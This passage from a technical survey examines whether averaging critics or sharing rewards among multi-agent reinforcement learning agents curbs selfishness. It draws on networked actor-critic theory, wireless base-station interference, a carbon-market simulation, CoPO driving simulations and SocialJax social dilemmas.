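The second algorithm shares a critic and also trains every actor on an estimated team reward. The first algorithm does so implicitly, because its averaged action values already contain the mean reward. A comparison between either algorithm and independent learners would therefore vary both the critic and the effective reward.

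### The convergence theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove that both algorithms converge under these main conditions:

- **Linear critics.** Each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed, bounded features, such as Q(s, a) = ω · φ(s, a). No feature may be redundant, and no weighted sum of the critic's features may be the same non-zero constant everywhere, because relative values are determined only up to a constant.
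- **Two time scales.** The step sizes shrink over time, and the actor's shrink faster than the critic's, so the policies barely change while the critics settle. Each sequence of step sizes must add up to infinity, while the squares add up to a finite number.
- **A connected network.** Links may fail at random, but information from every agent must be able to reach every other agent over time.
- **Balanced averaging weights.** The weights that each agent applies to the critics it combines add up to one. The weights that all agents together give to any one agent's critic must also add up to one, at least on average.

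The theorem also requires bounded rewards, policies that give every action some probability, and an environment in which every state remains reachable.

Without the balance condition, the critics can agree but count some agents' rewards more than others'. Suppose three agents in a line each take a plain average of their own critic and their neighbours'. The end agents use weights of one half and the middle agent uses weights of one third. The critics would still come to agree, but the middle agent's rewards would count for 3/7 of the total and each end agent's for 2/7. Metropolis weights are one way to avoid this. They give each link a weight of 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of the two agents' numbers of neighbours, and leave the remainder on the agent's own critic. The agents need to know only how many neighbours their neighbours have. The three agents in the background section's gossip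 example used these weights.

If the policies stay fixed, every agent's critic converges with probability one to the same parameters, the ones an ordinary temporal-difference learner would reach if it saw all the rewards. If the policies change slowly, they converge to a point where the average actor update is zero. That point is close to a local optimum of J if the features can represent the true values well. A local optimum may still be poor, like the result of 5 in the Climb Game. The theorem also does not cover neural networks, and temporal-difference learning with nonlinear critics can fail to converge even for a single agent.

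### Tests against a central controller

In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues simulated 20 agents with two actions each in an environment with 20 states. With about a million joint actions, a full table of action values would need some 21 million entries, whereas each critic in the first algorithm had ten parameters. The researchers drew every agent's mean reward for each state and joint action at random between 0 and 4. At each step, they drew a new communication network with about a fifth of all possible links. They compared both algorithms with centralised versions in which a controller had access to all the rewards. The networked agents reached the same long-run average return as the centralised versions and learned similar policies. The networked critics agreed with one another long before the policies settled, but took longer than the centralised critics to reach their final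 values.

The second experiment used neural networks, each with one hidden layer of 24 units. Ten agents moved around a square, and each had its own landmark to reach. An agent's reward was minus its distance from that landmark, minus a further 1 for a collision. This total was multiplied by a random factor between 0 and 2, which made some agents' rewards count more than others'. Over ten runs of 200 episodes, both algorithms came close to their centralised versions but learned slightly more slowly. The algorithm with state values seemed to reach higher and less variable returns than the one with action values.

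These results are good evidence that averaging with neighbours can replace a central controller. They provide little evidence about whether it curbs selfishness, because neither experiment included agents that learned from their own rewards without averaging. The conflicts of interest were also mild. In the first experiment they arose by chance from random rewards, and in the second, an agent that heads for its own landmark and avoids collisions already does most of what the team needs.

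### An agreement made in advance

Both algorithms assume that the agents have already agreed to maximise the mean reward. Zhang and colleagues state that they study the collaborative setting and leave competitive agents to future research. Their algorithms let agents carry out such an agreement without a controller and without reporting their rewards, but don't give them a reason to make it.

Some agents would have a good reason to refuse to take part. In a hypothetical two-agent version of Cleanup, each agent earns 1 if nobody cleans the river. If agent A cleans, A earns 0 and agent B earns 7. The mean reward rises from 1 to 3.5, so the algorithm trains A to clean. A is then worse off than if it had never taken part, and the algorithm does not compensate it from B's reward.

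In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents gain from the agreement because each earns 3 instead of 1. But A would earn 5 if it trained its actor on its own reward while B relied on the averaged critic, so choosing whether to honour the agreement is itself a prisoner's dilemma. A later section examines what happens when one agent stops averaging.

### Averaging value targets when agents see only part of the situation

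Few real agents can observe the whole state and everyone's actions. *Networked Agents in the Dark* (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) drops this requirement. Each agent sees only its own observations oᵢ and receives private rewards. The designer's goal is again a high mean reward, now with discounting. Varela and colleagues argue that averaging the critics' parameters is enough for cooperation if the critics are linear and the agents see everything, but not if agents have only partial views or use neural networks.

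A critic that receives only its own agent's observation is also close to an own-view critic, so averaging such critics should do little to blend the agents' interests.

Their method, double networked averaging (DNA), averages something else first. After an episode, each agent computes the target that its critic would normally learn from at each time step:

yᵢ = rᵢ + γV(oᵢ′; ωᵢ)

The agents average these numbers with their neighbours for K rounds. Each then trains its critic to predict the averaged target ȳ from its own observation, and trains its actor with ȳ − V(oᵢ) as the advantage. If K = 0, they are independent learners. As K grows, ȳ approaches the mean reward plus the discounted mean of the agents' next values, so each agent in effect trains on a team reward. At longer intervals, the agents also average the parameters of their critics and actors.

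In the actor-critic experiments, K was 5 and only one randomly chosen link was open in each round. Two linked agents both adopt the average of their values. Among three agents, five rounds remove on average about 97 per cent of the squared disagreement, so very little communication is enough to produce a nearly complete team target.

Varela and colleagues used six tasks. Three are versions of a foraging game in which agents on a grid collect fruit. Some fruits are too heavy for one agent to lift, and only the agents that lift a fruit earn a reward. In Adversary, two teammates guard a landmark, and in Spread, three agents try to get close to landmarks without colliding. In Tag, three slow predators chase a faster prey, and only the predator that catches it earns the ten-point reward. The table shows each method's best average return during training, over ten runs.

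| Task | Independent learners, own reward | Averaged critics | DNA | Centralised training, team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, easy | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Foraging, medium | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Foraging, hard | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Adversary | 16.30 | 16.46 | 17.68 | 17.39 |
| Spread | −94.39 | −93.49 | −91.96 | −92.19 |
| Tag | 19.10 | 19.63 | 26.09 | 26.63 |

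Averaging critics was clearly worse than learning alone in easy foraging, but in most of the other tasks the gap was small compared with the margins of error. DNA came close to centralised training in every task.

Tag is the most relevant task here, because a predator that drives the prey towards a partner earns nothing for it. DNA raised the return in Tag by more than a third over independent learning. Its agents also averaged their actors, but a further experiment added the components one at a time. When agents that already averaged their critics also averaged their targets, but not yet their actors, the return in Tag rose markedly. The same change raised the return less in hard foraging, and Varela and colleagues report that it helped in two of the other four tasks.

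This comes close to separating the effect of a shared critic from that of a shared reward, and it suggests that the reward explains the gain in Tag. But Varela and colleagues based the critic-averaging method on Zhang and colleagues' second algorithm and describe it as including a network that estimates the team's return, so it may not be a pure case of agents with private rewards. Besides a team reward, the centralised agents had everyone's observations and a common set of parameters. None of the tasks was designed as a social dilemma, and Varela and colleagues explicitly distinguish their work from research on social dilemmas. They have in mind systems such as traffic lights, where each light measures only local traffic but the designer wants all of them to serve the whole network.

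Results were less favourable with Q-learning, where an agent picks the action with the highest estimated value. These agents have no separate actor, so averaging their value networks also averages their policies. In Tag, the DNA version earned 15.8, hardly more than the 15.5 of independent learners and far less than the 23.3 of a centrally trained team. In foraging, agents did better when they averaged only their parameters and not their targets. Varela and colleagues suggest that the best policy these agents can learn there may be to walk to the nearest fruit and try to lift it, whatever the others are doing. If so, there is little selfishness for a team reward to correct, and the shared reward makes it harder for an agent to tell what its own actions achieved.

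They also criticise Zhang and colleagues' first algorithm. Its critic has to cover every combination of actions, and, according to earlier work they cite, the algorithm can get stuck in a poor Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve the outcome by changing its policy alone. Getting stuck this way is consistent with the convergence theorem, which guarantees only a local optimum.

### Distributed value decomposition

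In *Distributed Value Decomposition Networks with Networked Agents*, Varela, Sardinha and Melo (2025) extend the approach to agents that receive a team reward from the start. They begin with value decomposition, a centralised method that gives each agent its own action-value network and estimates the team's value by summing the agents' values. They show that centralised training adjusts every agent's network according to the sum of all agents' temporal-difference errors.

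In the distributed version, each agent computes its own error, averages it once with its neighbours and multiplies the result by the number of agents to estimate that sum. For example, if three agents have errors of 2, −1 and 5, the sum is 6, so the second agent should raise its estimate even though its own error is negative. These agents share errors but keep their networks separate. A second version, for agents with the same kinds of observations and actions, also averages the networks' parameters and uses gradient tracking. In gradient tracking, each agent keeps a running estimate of the team's average gradient, averages it with its neighbours' estimates and adds the latest change in its own gradient.

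Varela and colleagues tested both versions on team-reward forms of the six tasks above and on four tasks in a robot simulator. The version that shares only errors matched or beat centralised value decomposition on six of the ten tasks. The version with gradient tracking beat independent Q-learners on five of them.

The gains were uneven across the robot tasks. In Material Transport, two fast robots that carry little and two slow ones that carry a lot must empty two zones. Independent learners earned 12.8, agents that shared errors earned 18.1 and centrally trained agents earned 21.8. In Warehouse, where six robots must cross one another's paths, agents that shared errors earned 28.7, more than independent learners (22.0) or centrally trained agents (23.7). In Arctic Transport, where two drones guide two ground robots across ice and water, agents that shared errors again beat independent learners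 (−37.6 against −43.5), but agents that used gradient tracking did worse than both, at −49.5. The independent learners also received the team reward, so no agent had a selfish incentive to overcome, and the differences reflect how well the agents learned to coordinate.

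## Base stations that share a critic to limit interference

Neighbouring mobile base stations often use the same frequencies, so a station that transmits more strongly serves its own users better but disturbs its neighbours' signals. Farajzadeh and Erol-Kantarci (2026), in *FedCritic*, let each station keep its own policy and average only its critic with its neighbours'. In simulation, these stations interfered less with one another and carried more data than stations trained with a centralised critic. But the stations sharing critics also trained on a team reward, so the result doesn't show that the shared critic curbed selfishness.

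### Interference as a social dilemma

Each station divides its radio band into narrow channels called subcarriers. How much data a user receives on a subcarrier depends on the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR):

SINR = signal power / (interference power + noise power)

The data rate is proportional to log₂(1 + SINR). Suppose two stations share two subcarriers. Each can transmit with power 1 on each subcarrier, both stations' signals reach all users at full strength, and the noise is 0.1. If each station keeps to its own subcarrier, the SINR is 10 and each gets a rate of log₂(11), or 3.46. If one station uses both subcarriers, it gets 4.39 and the other gets 0.93. If both stations use both subcarriers, each gets 1.87, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

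The temptation depends on the power limit, though. Suppose each station has a total power of 1 to divide between the subcarriers. A station that splits its power equally while the other keeps to one subcarrier now earns only 3.13, so it does better by staying on its own subcarrier. If both split their power, each earns 1.75, and a station that withdraws to one subcarrier while the other keeps splitting earns only 1.42. A station therefore has reason to split its power only if it expects the other to do the same. The stations in FedCritic have a total limit of this kind, so one can't assume that selfish stations would gain by exploiting cooperative ones.

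Game theorists have found similar conflicts in wireless networks. *Energy Efficiency in Multi-Hop CDMA Networks* (2008) studies users who each choose their own transmit power. With two of the three receiver types studied, the users settle at power levels where everyone could gain if they all cut power slightly. *Correlated Equilibria in Wireless Power Control Games* (2020) also describes the outcome of selfish power control as often inefficient.

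### The reward

In each time slot, a FedCritic station decides for every subcarrier whether to transmit, to which user and at what power. It sees its own measurements and a summary of how often its neighbours have recently used each subcarrier. Its contribution to the reward is

r̃ₙ = Σ Rₘ + Σ QₘRₘ − λLₙ

The sums run over the station's users, and Rₘ is user m's data rate. Lₙ estimates the interference the station causes, by multiplying its power on each subcarrier by the average strength with which its signal reaches neighbouring cells. λ determines how heavily Lₙ counts.

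The middle term is a service guarantee. Qₘ records how far user m has fallen behind a minimum rate, and after each slot it becomes

Qₘ ← max(0, Qₘ + R_min − Rₘ)

If the guaranteed minimum is 2 per slot and a user receives 1.5 per slot for ten slots, Q rises from 0 to 5. Each further unit of data for that user then has a weight of 6, which is 1 for the data itself plus 5 for the guarantee.

The original objective also subtracts QₘR_min. Farajzadeh and Erol-Kantarci leave this term out of the reward because a station's current action can't change it. But earlier actions can, so a station that plans ahead could gain by letting a user's backlog build up and then collecting the higher reward for serving that user.

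Every station receives the same team reward, which is the sum of all the stations' contributions. Interference lowers this reward in two ways, through the data that neighbours lose and through an explicit penalty. Even a station that trained on r̃ₙ alone would not be fully selfish, because it would still be penalised for the interference it caused.

In Zhang and colleagues' 2018 algorithms, averaging critics allowed agents to pursue the mean reward without knowing one another's rewards. FedCritic's stations already receive the sum of all rewards, so they have no conflicting interests for averaging to reconcile. The system also needs a way to total contributions from the whole network in every slot, although stations exchange critics only with their neighbours.

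### What the theorem and the bound prove

Each station trains its actor with PPO and has a critic that estimates the future team reward from the station's own observation. The stations periodically gossip-average their critics' parameters ψₙ, with balanced weights like those in the previous section.

Farajzadeh and Erol-Kantarci prove a consensus theorem for this process when all policies stay fixed. The theorem requires a connected network, smooth critic losses, unbiased gradient estimates of limited size, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. Under these conditions, the expected squared difference between each critic and the average critic goes to zero. The average critic also repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to points where the gradient of the mean loss is zero, though such a point need not be the best possible critic.

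The proof works because each averaging step multiplies the disagreement by at most a fixed factor below one, while local learning adds less and less new disagreement. For seven stations in a line, with the Metropolis weights described in the previous section, this factor is about 0.93. Without new learning, disagreement would halve within about ten rounds.

A second result concerns the advantages that train the actors. Let Âₙ be station n's one-step advantage estimate, and Â_avg the estimate it would get from the average critic ψ̄. Then

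E|Âₙ − Â_avg| ≤ (1 + β) L_V E‖ψₙ − ψ̄‖

Here β is the discount factor and L_V is the most a critic's output can change per unit change in its parameters. Both estimates contain the same reward, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the difference between the critics' values for the next observation, multiplied by β, and the difference between their values for the current one. Each difference in value is at most L_V times the distance between the critics' parameters.

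As the critics become more alike, these differences in advantages disappear, but the critics' estimates can still be inaccurate. Seven critics that all returned zero for every observation would satisfy the bound and give the actors no information about the future. The results also don't show that the whole learning loop converges, because in practice the policies change while the critics learn. Farajzadeh and Erol-Kantarci explicitly leave that question open.

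### The simulation

The simulated network had seven stations in a line, each with eight users and the same 32 subcarriers. Each station had a total power of 1 and five power levels per subcarrier. Training lasted 250 updates of 128 slots each, and the stations averaged their critics after every update. The researchers repeated the training with six random seeds and tested each run on six episodes of 24 slots.

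The experiments compared FedCritic with five other methods. Two were versions of MAPPO, the centralised-critic method, one with the backlog variables Q and one without. The third, FedActor, averaged the stations' policies instead of their critics. The last two were fixed rules, a greedy one that ignored interference and a more cautious one built around the service guarantees.

FedCritic reached the highest total data rate of the four learning methods. Its median rate in the final tests was also the highest, and its results varied less than the other learners'. It had the best signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR), followed by FedActor, with both MAPPO versions much lower.

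The methods differed most in how often neighbouring stations transmitted on the same subcarrier. With MAPPO, these collisions were close to the maximum, and the version with backlog variables kept nearly all subcarriers busy at every station. FedCritic and FedActor both greatly reduced collisions. FedCritic's stations learned to use different subcarriers from their neighbours, which explains the better signals.

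These results are evidence that averaging can help stations coordinate, but they are weak evidence about selfishness because the cooperative model gives every station the team reward. MAPPO's stations collided almost constantly even though they had no selfish objective, so poor learning alone can cause frequent collisions in this simulation. FedActor's success suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on averaging the critic in particular.

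Even the effect of critic averaging on coordination is hard to isolate, because FedCritic and MAPPO differ both in what their critics observe and in how the stations train them. A direct test would compare FedCritic with stations that have the same team reward and local critics but don't average the critics, and the simulation had no such group.

### An experiment that separates the reward from the critic

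To find out whether a shared critic makes selfish stations less selfish, researchers could train four groups:

| | Separate critics | Averaged critics |
|---|---|---|
| **Own reward** | Selfish baseline | Tests the shared critic alone |
| **Team reward** | Tests the shared reward alone | FedCritic's arrangement |

Comparing the two groups in the top row would show how averaging affects stations that keep their own rewards. Comparing those in the left column would show the effect of the team reward without averaging. Comparing those in the bottom row would show whether averaging helps stations that already share a goal, which is the main benefit FedCritic's designers claim.

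Each station's own reward should include only the data rates and service guarantees of its own users. If it kept the penalty for interference caused, the supposedly selfish stations would already have a reason to limit their interference. All four groups should also start from the same networks, see the same observations and train for the same length of time.

The researchers would first have to check that the network is a social dilemma. They could place one station trained on its own reward among stations trained on the team reward, and measure what it gains and what the others lose. Repeating the test with a station from the group that kept individual rewards but averaged their critics would show whether averaging reduced exploitation of the other stations. Total data rate alone can't show this, because it also rises when selfish stations learn to use their equipment better.

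It also matters that FedCritic's critic estimates the value of states rather than actions. Interference does most of its damage in the same slot in which the interfering station gains. If each station had its own reward, it would share only its estimate of future rewards, as in the earlier commons example, so its actor would not learn from the neighbour's immediate loss. Averaging such critics would leave most of the incentive to act selfishly, even if every station's critic used the same description of the whole network.

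Averaged joint-state action values would include the immediate loss. In the illustration without a limit on total power, they would be 3.46 if both stations keep to their own subcarriers, 2.66 if one encroaches and 1.87 if both do. Keeping to its own subcarrier would therefore have the higher value for each station, whatever the other does. The experiment should test this kind of critic alongside FedCritic's, because a negative result from FedCritic's alone might only mean that its critic could not have worked.

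### Partial evidence

No study here covers all four cells of the table, but several cover some of them. In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues changed the reward for agents that share a policy network by default. A common reward raised the mean return from 67 to 420 in open Harvest and from 0 to 970 in Cleanup. Cleanup agents did better still, at 1,780, when another agent's reward counted half as much as their own. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward makes it easier to tell which of an agent's actions led to reward. A row for partly shared rewards would therefore be worth adding to the experiment.

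In *Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management*, Dahal and Vaezi (2025) simulated two base stations and found that a common reward did not help. Stations that exchanged selected experiences achieved a higher total data rate than stations with a common reward or stations that shared nothing. They argue that a common reward punishes every station when one does badly. However, their reward formula counts only a station's own users, while their training procedure refers to the data rate of the whole network, so it is unclear whether the stations that shared experience were pursuing their own rewards.

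Hu, Deng and Aghvami (2021), in *Scalable Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Wireless Networks*, gave 20 access points local rewards and averaged both their actors and their critics. Each access point chose which neighbours to cooperate with in serving users. Performance rose to the level of a fixed cooperation plan and then fell, which Hu and colleagues attribute partly to averaging experience from dissimilar locations. The rewards weren't entirely private, because each access point counted all users within its range and neighbours were therefore rewarded for some of the same users.

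*FedCritic-MIMO* (Farajzadeh and Erol-Kantarci, 2026), an August 2026 follow-up to FedCritic, is the closest match to the top row of the table. It again simulated seven stations with eight users each, but gave every station 32 antennas, which let it direct signals towards particular users. Each station trained on its own data rates and service guarantees. Its critic took the station's own observation as input and had two parts, one that the station could share with neighbours and a final one that it kept private.

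In the main method, a station shared its critic only when the critic had changed enough, with a lower threshold when its users had a large backlog or suffered strong interference. It sent only the largest changes, about a fifth of the parameters. In averaging, neighbours that interfered with each other more also received more weight. The researchers tested each method on radio conditions it had not met in training:

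| Method | Mean reward | Mean SINR (dB) | Interference per unit of data (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective sharing | 57.0 | −2.3 | 1.78 |
| Selective timing, all changes sent | 53.3 | −4.0 | 2.03 |
| Centralised critic | 53.1 | −4.8 | 1.93 |
| No sharing | 52.2 | −5.1 | 1.98 |
| Full sharing after every update | 50.3 | −5.6 | 2.40 |

Compared with no sharing, selective sharing reduced interference per unit of data by about 10 per cent, but full sharing increased it by about 21 per cent. If averaging critics alone made stations less selfish, full sharing should not have increased interference. The two methods that sent uncompressed changes exchanged almost the same amount of data, yet their rewards differed by 3 points, more than the gap between full sharing and no sharing. Each method had six training runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

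The gain from selective sharing may have come from better learning instead of greater restraint. A station that aims its signals more accurately serves its own users better and interferes less with its neighbours, without giving anything up. The private part of each critic also lets stations assign different values to similar situations, which makes it less likely that averaging blended their interests.

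Two features of the design further weaken the test. The formal reward contains no penalty for the interference a station causes, but Farajzadeh and Erol-Kantarci describe one additional baseline as lacking such a penalty, which suggests that the other methods may have included one. All the learners also started from the same policies, pretrained to imitate a teacher, so stations that did not share a critic may have kept some restraint that they would not have learned from their own rewards.

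## Shared critics among agents who keep their own rewards: a carbon market and road traffic

The stations in FedCritic-MIMO trained on their own rewards and kept the last part of each critic private. *EU-ETS under attack?* (Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2026) divided a critic similarly among competing power companies. The companies shared most of the critic, but each had its own critic output and kept its own profit as its reward. They behaved much like companies that shared nothing.

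### A market of profit-seeking companies

The EU's Emissions Trading System makes power stations pay for the carbon dioxide they emit. This raises the price of electricity and makes renewable power more profitable. In 2026 the Italian government adopted the Decreto Bollette, a decree that proposes to compensate gas-fired stations for the carbon price so that they can offer cheaper electricity, and to recover the money through consumers' bills. Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated how this would affect investment, costs and emissions between 2025 and 2040.

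Their simplified Italian market has 16 companies, half of them incumbents with existing power stations and half new entrants. Every station must offer electricity at its marginal cost, so companies can't push up prices through their daily bids. The companies choose what to build and which old gas-fired stations to close, and they bid in auctions for long-term contracts. A company's reward is its profit from all these markets minus its investment costs, discounted at 8 per cent a year.

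Another agent, the policymaker, learns how much renewable and storage capacity to auction. Its reward falls with the total cost of electricity and the cost of emissions, and rises with tax revenue. A company's reward has no such terms, so the company considers emissions only as far as the carbon price affects its profit.

### One critic with separate outputs

In the main simulations, each agent had its own actor and critic and trained with independent PPO. A supplementary comparison used MAPPO. The MAPPO critic compressed each agent's observations into eight numbers, then combined the numbers from all agents in a shared network. Separate final layers turned the result into one value for each agent. This critic was centralised rather than federated, since there were no separate copies to average.

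Training reduces the sum of the agents' squared errors,

(V₁(s) − G₁)² + (V₂(s) − G₂)² + … + (V_N(s) − G_N)²

where Vᵢ(s) is the output of agent i's head and Gᵢ is an estimate of agent i's own return. Because each agent has its own head, the critic does not have to blend their returns, as an averaged joint-state critic does.

The shared network learns whatever helps predict anyone's return, such as how growing demand affects prices. Each head uses this to predict one company's profit. If company A's errors change the shared network in a way that distorts company B's value estimate, further training corrects that estimate towards B's own profit, so the companies still have separate aims.

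Large companies could still dominate the shared network, because their errors are larger. Suppose one company's returns typically vary by 20 and another's by 1. Their typical squared errors would be 400 and 1, so training would mostly reduce the first company's errors. Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues avoid this by rescaling each agent's returns using the running mean and standard deviation of that agent's returns. This gives the companies similar influence over what the network learns, but it doesn't make any company value another's profit.

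*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) uses the same kind of critic to test reward functions written by a language model. All agents also share one actor, but each output of the critic predicts one agent's return. According to the paper, moving a bonus from one agent to another changes what both learn, even though the team's total reward stays the same. A critic with a single output fitted to the team's total would not reflect this change.

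In the electricity market, even a critic with one blended output would have had limited influence, because the companies' advantage estimates rely heavily on real rewards. With a λ of 0.995 and six steps in a simulated year, about 74 per cent of the weight for a consequence ten years away is on the company's own later rewards and 26 per cent is on the critic.

### What the companies learned

Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the two algorithms in one market design, with and without the carbon price for gas stations, and repeated each case three times. Rewards followed similar paths during training whether or not the agents shared a critic, and total costs and emissions also ended up close. The main difference was that the independent learners built more solar power through the auctions, while the agents with a shared critic built more offshore wind.

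The companies remained self-interested. In the main simulations, they first invested too much, which lost them money but kept electricity cheap and emissions low. They then learned to invest less until they made steady profits. These stayed above the near-zero profits that economists expect under perfect competition. Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of companies and to implicit coordination that develops over repeated training. Companies also learned to wait for auctions instead of building at their own risk.

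Removing the carbon price from gas-fired power stations' bids made electricity cheaper at first but made renewable investment less profitable. The table shows the effects in the main simulations, in which the agents shared no critic.

| Support for new capacity | Total cost, 2025–2040 | Emissions, 2025–2040 | Emissions in the last part of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments for reliable capacity only | −11.9% | +56.9% | +98.8% |
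| Plus small renewable and storage auctions | −10.7% | +35.1% | +45.3% |
| Plus medium auctions | −8.8% | +24.6% | +33.6% |
| Plus large auctions | −10.6% | +8.2% | +15.6% |

The savings shrank over time because consumers still had to pay for the extra emissions. With medium auctions, costs in the last part of the period were only 2 per cent lower than with the full carbon price. In that design, the solar power that companies added without long-term contracts fell from 1.54 gigawatts a year to 0.02. When the government restored the carbon price after four years, on a date the companies couldn't predict, costs rose to at least what they would have been without the decree, because investment had been delayed.

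The runs with a shared critic, all of which used medium auctions, led to the same conclusions. Suppressing the carbon price lowered costs slightly, raised emissions substantially and discouraged investment outside the auctions. The critic received information about every agent, including the policymaker's observations of the whole system, but the companies still reacted to their own profits.

Three repetitions in one market design are enough to show that the shared critic had no large effect on these totals, but they can't rule out a small change in how companies treat one another. Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues also did not measure selfishness directly. They chose independent learners for the main study because a centralised critic needs much more memory as agents are added, and because real competitors would not pool their information.

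### Self-interested drivers

In an earlier study of road traffic, *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) tested changes to both the critic and the reward. They wanted simulated drivers that pursue their own destinations but also yield and queue as people do. They built five road scenes, including a roundabout, an intersection without traffic lights and a parking lot, each starting with 10 to 40 vehicles. The drivers controlled their vehicles directly with continuous signals.

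When each driver maximised its own reward independently, many rushed into the middle of the intersection. The resulting crashes and jams blocked others, and only about 60 per cent of vehicles reached their destinations.

Peng and colleagues then tried several centralised critics while leaving each driver's reward unchanged. One received the states of the four nearest vehicles in a single list. Another received the average state of all vehicles within ten metres. They also tested versions that added the neighbours' actions. Training was more stable with the average than with the list, and adding actions also improved stability. The version that used averages and actions worked best, so they tested it in all five scenes.

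The table compares success rates (the percentage of vehicles that reached their destinations) over eight training runs for each method. Coordinated policy optimisation (CoPO) is Peng and colleagues' own method.

| Training method | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward, independent learners | 70.8 | 60.5 | 82.9 | 72.4 | 61.1 |
| Own reward, centralised critic | 64.3 | 67.7 | 81.1 | 67.4 | 54.0 |
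| Average reward of all vehicles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average reward of nearby vehicles | 65.7 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 71.6 | 6.3 |
| CoPO | 73.7 | 79.0 | 86.1 | 79.7 | 65.0 |

The centralised critic helped at the intersection, where drivers most need to anticipate one another, but success rates were lower in the other four scenes. Peng and colleagues suggest that the constant change of neighbours makes the critic's input inconsistent. A vehicle that enters the ten-metre circle changes the average, even if nothing has changed for the driver. The critic also still estimated each driver's own return. Better predictions about nearby vehicles can help a driver avoid a crash that would hurt it too, but the driver still has no reason to accept a delay for someone else's benefit.

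### Why the average reward of all vehicles failed

No vehicle reached its destination in any scene when each driver's reward was replaced with the average over all vehicles, even though this should have removed the conflict of interest. Peng and colleagues explain that it is hard to connect one driver's behaviour with the average reward.

A simple calculation shows how faint the connection can be. Suppose that a decision changes a driver's own reward by d, and that every vehicle's reward also varies independently for other reasons, with standard deviation σ. In the average over N vehicles, the effect of the decision is d/N and the standard deviation of the noise is σ/√N. The ratio of effect to noise is therefore

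(d/N) / (σ/√N) = d / (σ√N)

instead of d/σ for the driver's own reward. Since the number of observations needed to detect an effect grows with the square of the noise, a driver among 40 vehicles needs about 40 times as many. Using the sum of the rewards instead of the average makes no difference, because it increases the effect and the noise equally.

A good critic can reduce the problem by predicting some of the variation and subtracting it. But the critics in this test received only what one vehicle could observe, and much of the variation came from vehicles elsewhere in the scene.

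Faint effects may not fully explain the failure, because training also failed in the parking lot, which started with only ten vehicles. Another possible cause is that a driver collects the average reward for as long as its vehicle remains in the scene. If that average is positive, a vehicle that waits somewhere safe keeps collecting reward from the others' progress, while one that arrives stops collecting it. Peng and colleagues did not test this possibility.

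Averaging critics can achieve only so much in large groups, because each agent has little effect on the group's mean return. An averaged joint-state critic gives each agent's actor an estimate of that mean, so the agent faces the same problem as a driver trained on the average reward. The algorithms of Zhang and colleagues worked with 20 agents, but every agent could observe the full state and all actions. With less information, an agent could stop being selfish and still fail to learn what would help the others.

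### Rewarding drivers for their neighbours' progress

CoPO narrows the group instead. At each step, it averages the rewards of all vehicles within a fixed distance, including the driver's own, to get a neighbourhood reward r^N. It then combines this with the driver's own reward r:

r^C = cos(φ) · r + sin(φ) · r^N

At φ = 0° the driver is selfish, and at 90° it maximises only the neighbourhood average. Negative angles reward it for harming its neighbours. Suppose that yielding lowers a driver's own reward by 1 and raises the reward of each of two neighbours by 3. The neighbourhood average rises by (−1 + 3 + 3)/3, or about 1.67, so yielding raises the combined reward when tan(φ) is more than 0.6, which means φ is above about 31°.

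The neighbourhood reward is easier to learn from than the average over all vehicles because it leaves out vehicles that the driver hardly affects. But drivers trained on this reward alone, with no separate reward for their own progress, did worse than CoPO's in every scene, and fewer than 7 per cent succeeded in the parking lot.

CoPO adjusts the angle during training. It updates the drivers' policies using the combined reward, estimates whether a different angle would have moved those policies in a direction that raises the average reward of all vehicles, and changes the angle accordingly. Each driver draws its angle from a normal distribution, so the algorithm makes these changes by learning the distribution's mean and spread.

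The average over all vehicles failed as a reward for individual drivers, but it is useful here. The algorithm uses it to adjust only two numbers and can estimate their effects from all drivers' combined experience, which probably makes the signal much easier to detect.

Drivers trained with CoPO learned to yield, queue and even reverse to make room, though some still cut in or rushed. The success rate at the intersection rose from about 60 to 79 per cent, and crashes became much rarer. CoPO also worked better than the other methods when Peng and colleagues changed the number of vehicles at the roundabout and the intersection after training.

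Another comparison helps separate the effect of the reward from that of the critic. Peng and colleagues trained CoPO with a fixed distribution of angles centred on 0°, so that drivers gave most weight to their own rewards. Success rates fell in every scene, including from 86 to 60 per cent at the tollgate and from 79 to 70 per cent at the intersection. The rest of the method stayed the same, so the weight on other drivers' rewards accounts for the difference.

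All vehicles in CoPO also use the same networks, including the critics, which always take one vehicle's local observation as input. The mostly selfish drivers therefore had a fully shared critic, but they still had lower success rates than drivers rewarded for their neighbours' progress. When Peng and colleagues also gave CoPO's critics information about nearby vehicles, success rates fell and training became unstable in some scenes.

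### Own and common rewards in benchmark games

The *SocialJax* comparison of individual and common rewards in the previous section showed how much the reward matters in games designed as social dilemmas. Guo and colleagues also tested social value orientation, which lowers an agent's reward when the ratio of the others' average reward to its own differs from a target. The target is an angle, with 0° for an individualistic agent and 90° for an altruistic one. The table shows the collective returns.

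| Game | 0° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 11.8 | 160.4 | 162.3 | 162.5 |
| Open Harvest | 79.7 | 68.3 | 238.4 | 254.5 |
| Cleanup | 0.02 | 50.6 | 1,060.3 | 1,410.5 |

In Coins, each of two players earns 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Giving equal weight to both players' rewards is enough for nearly the best result in Coins, while Harvest and Cleanup need agents to give much more weight to others' rewards. This difference is consistent with the difficulty of tracing an action's effects, because a stolen coin harms one player immediately, whereas cleaning the river in Cleanup helps seven players some time later.

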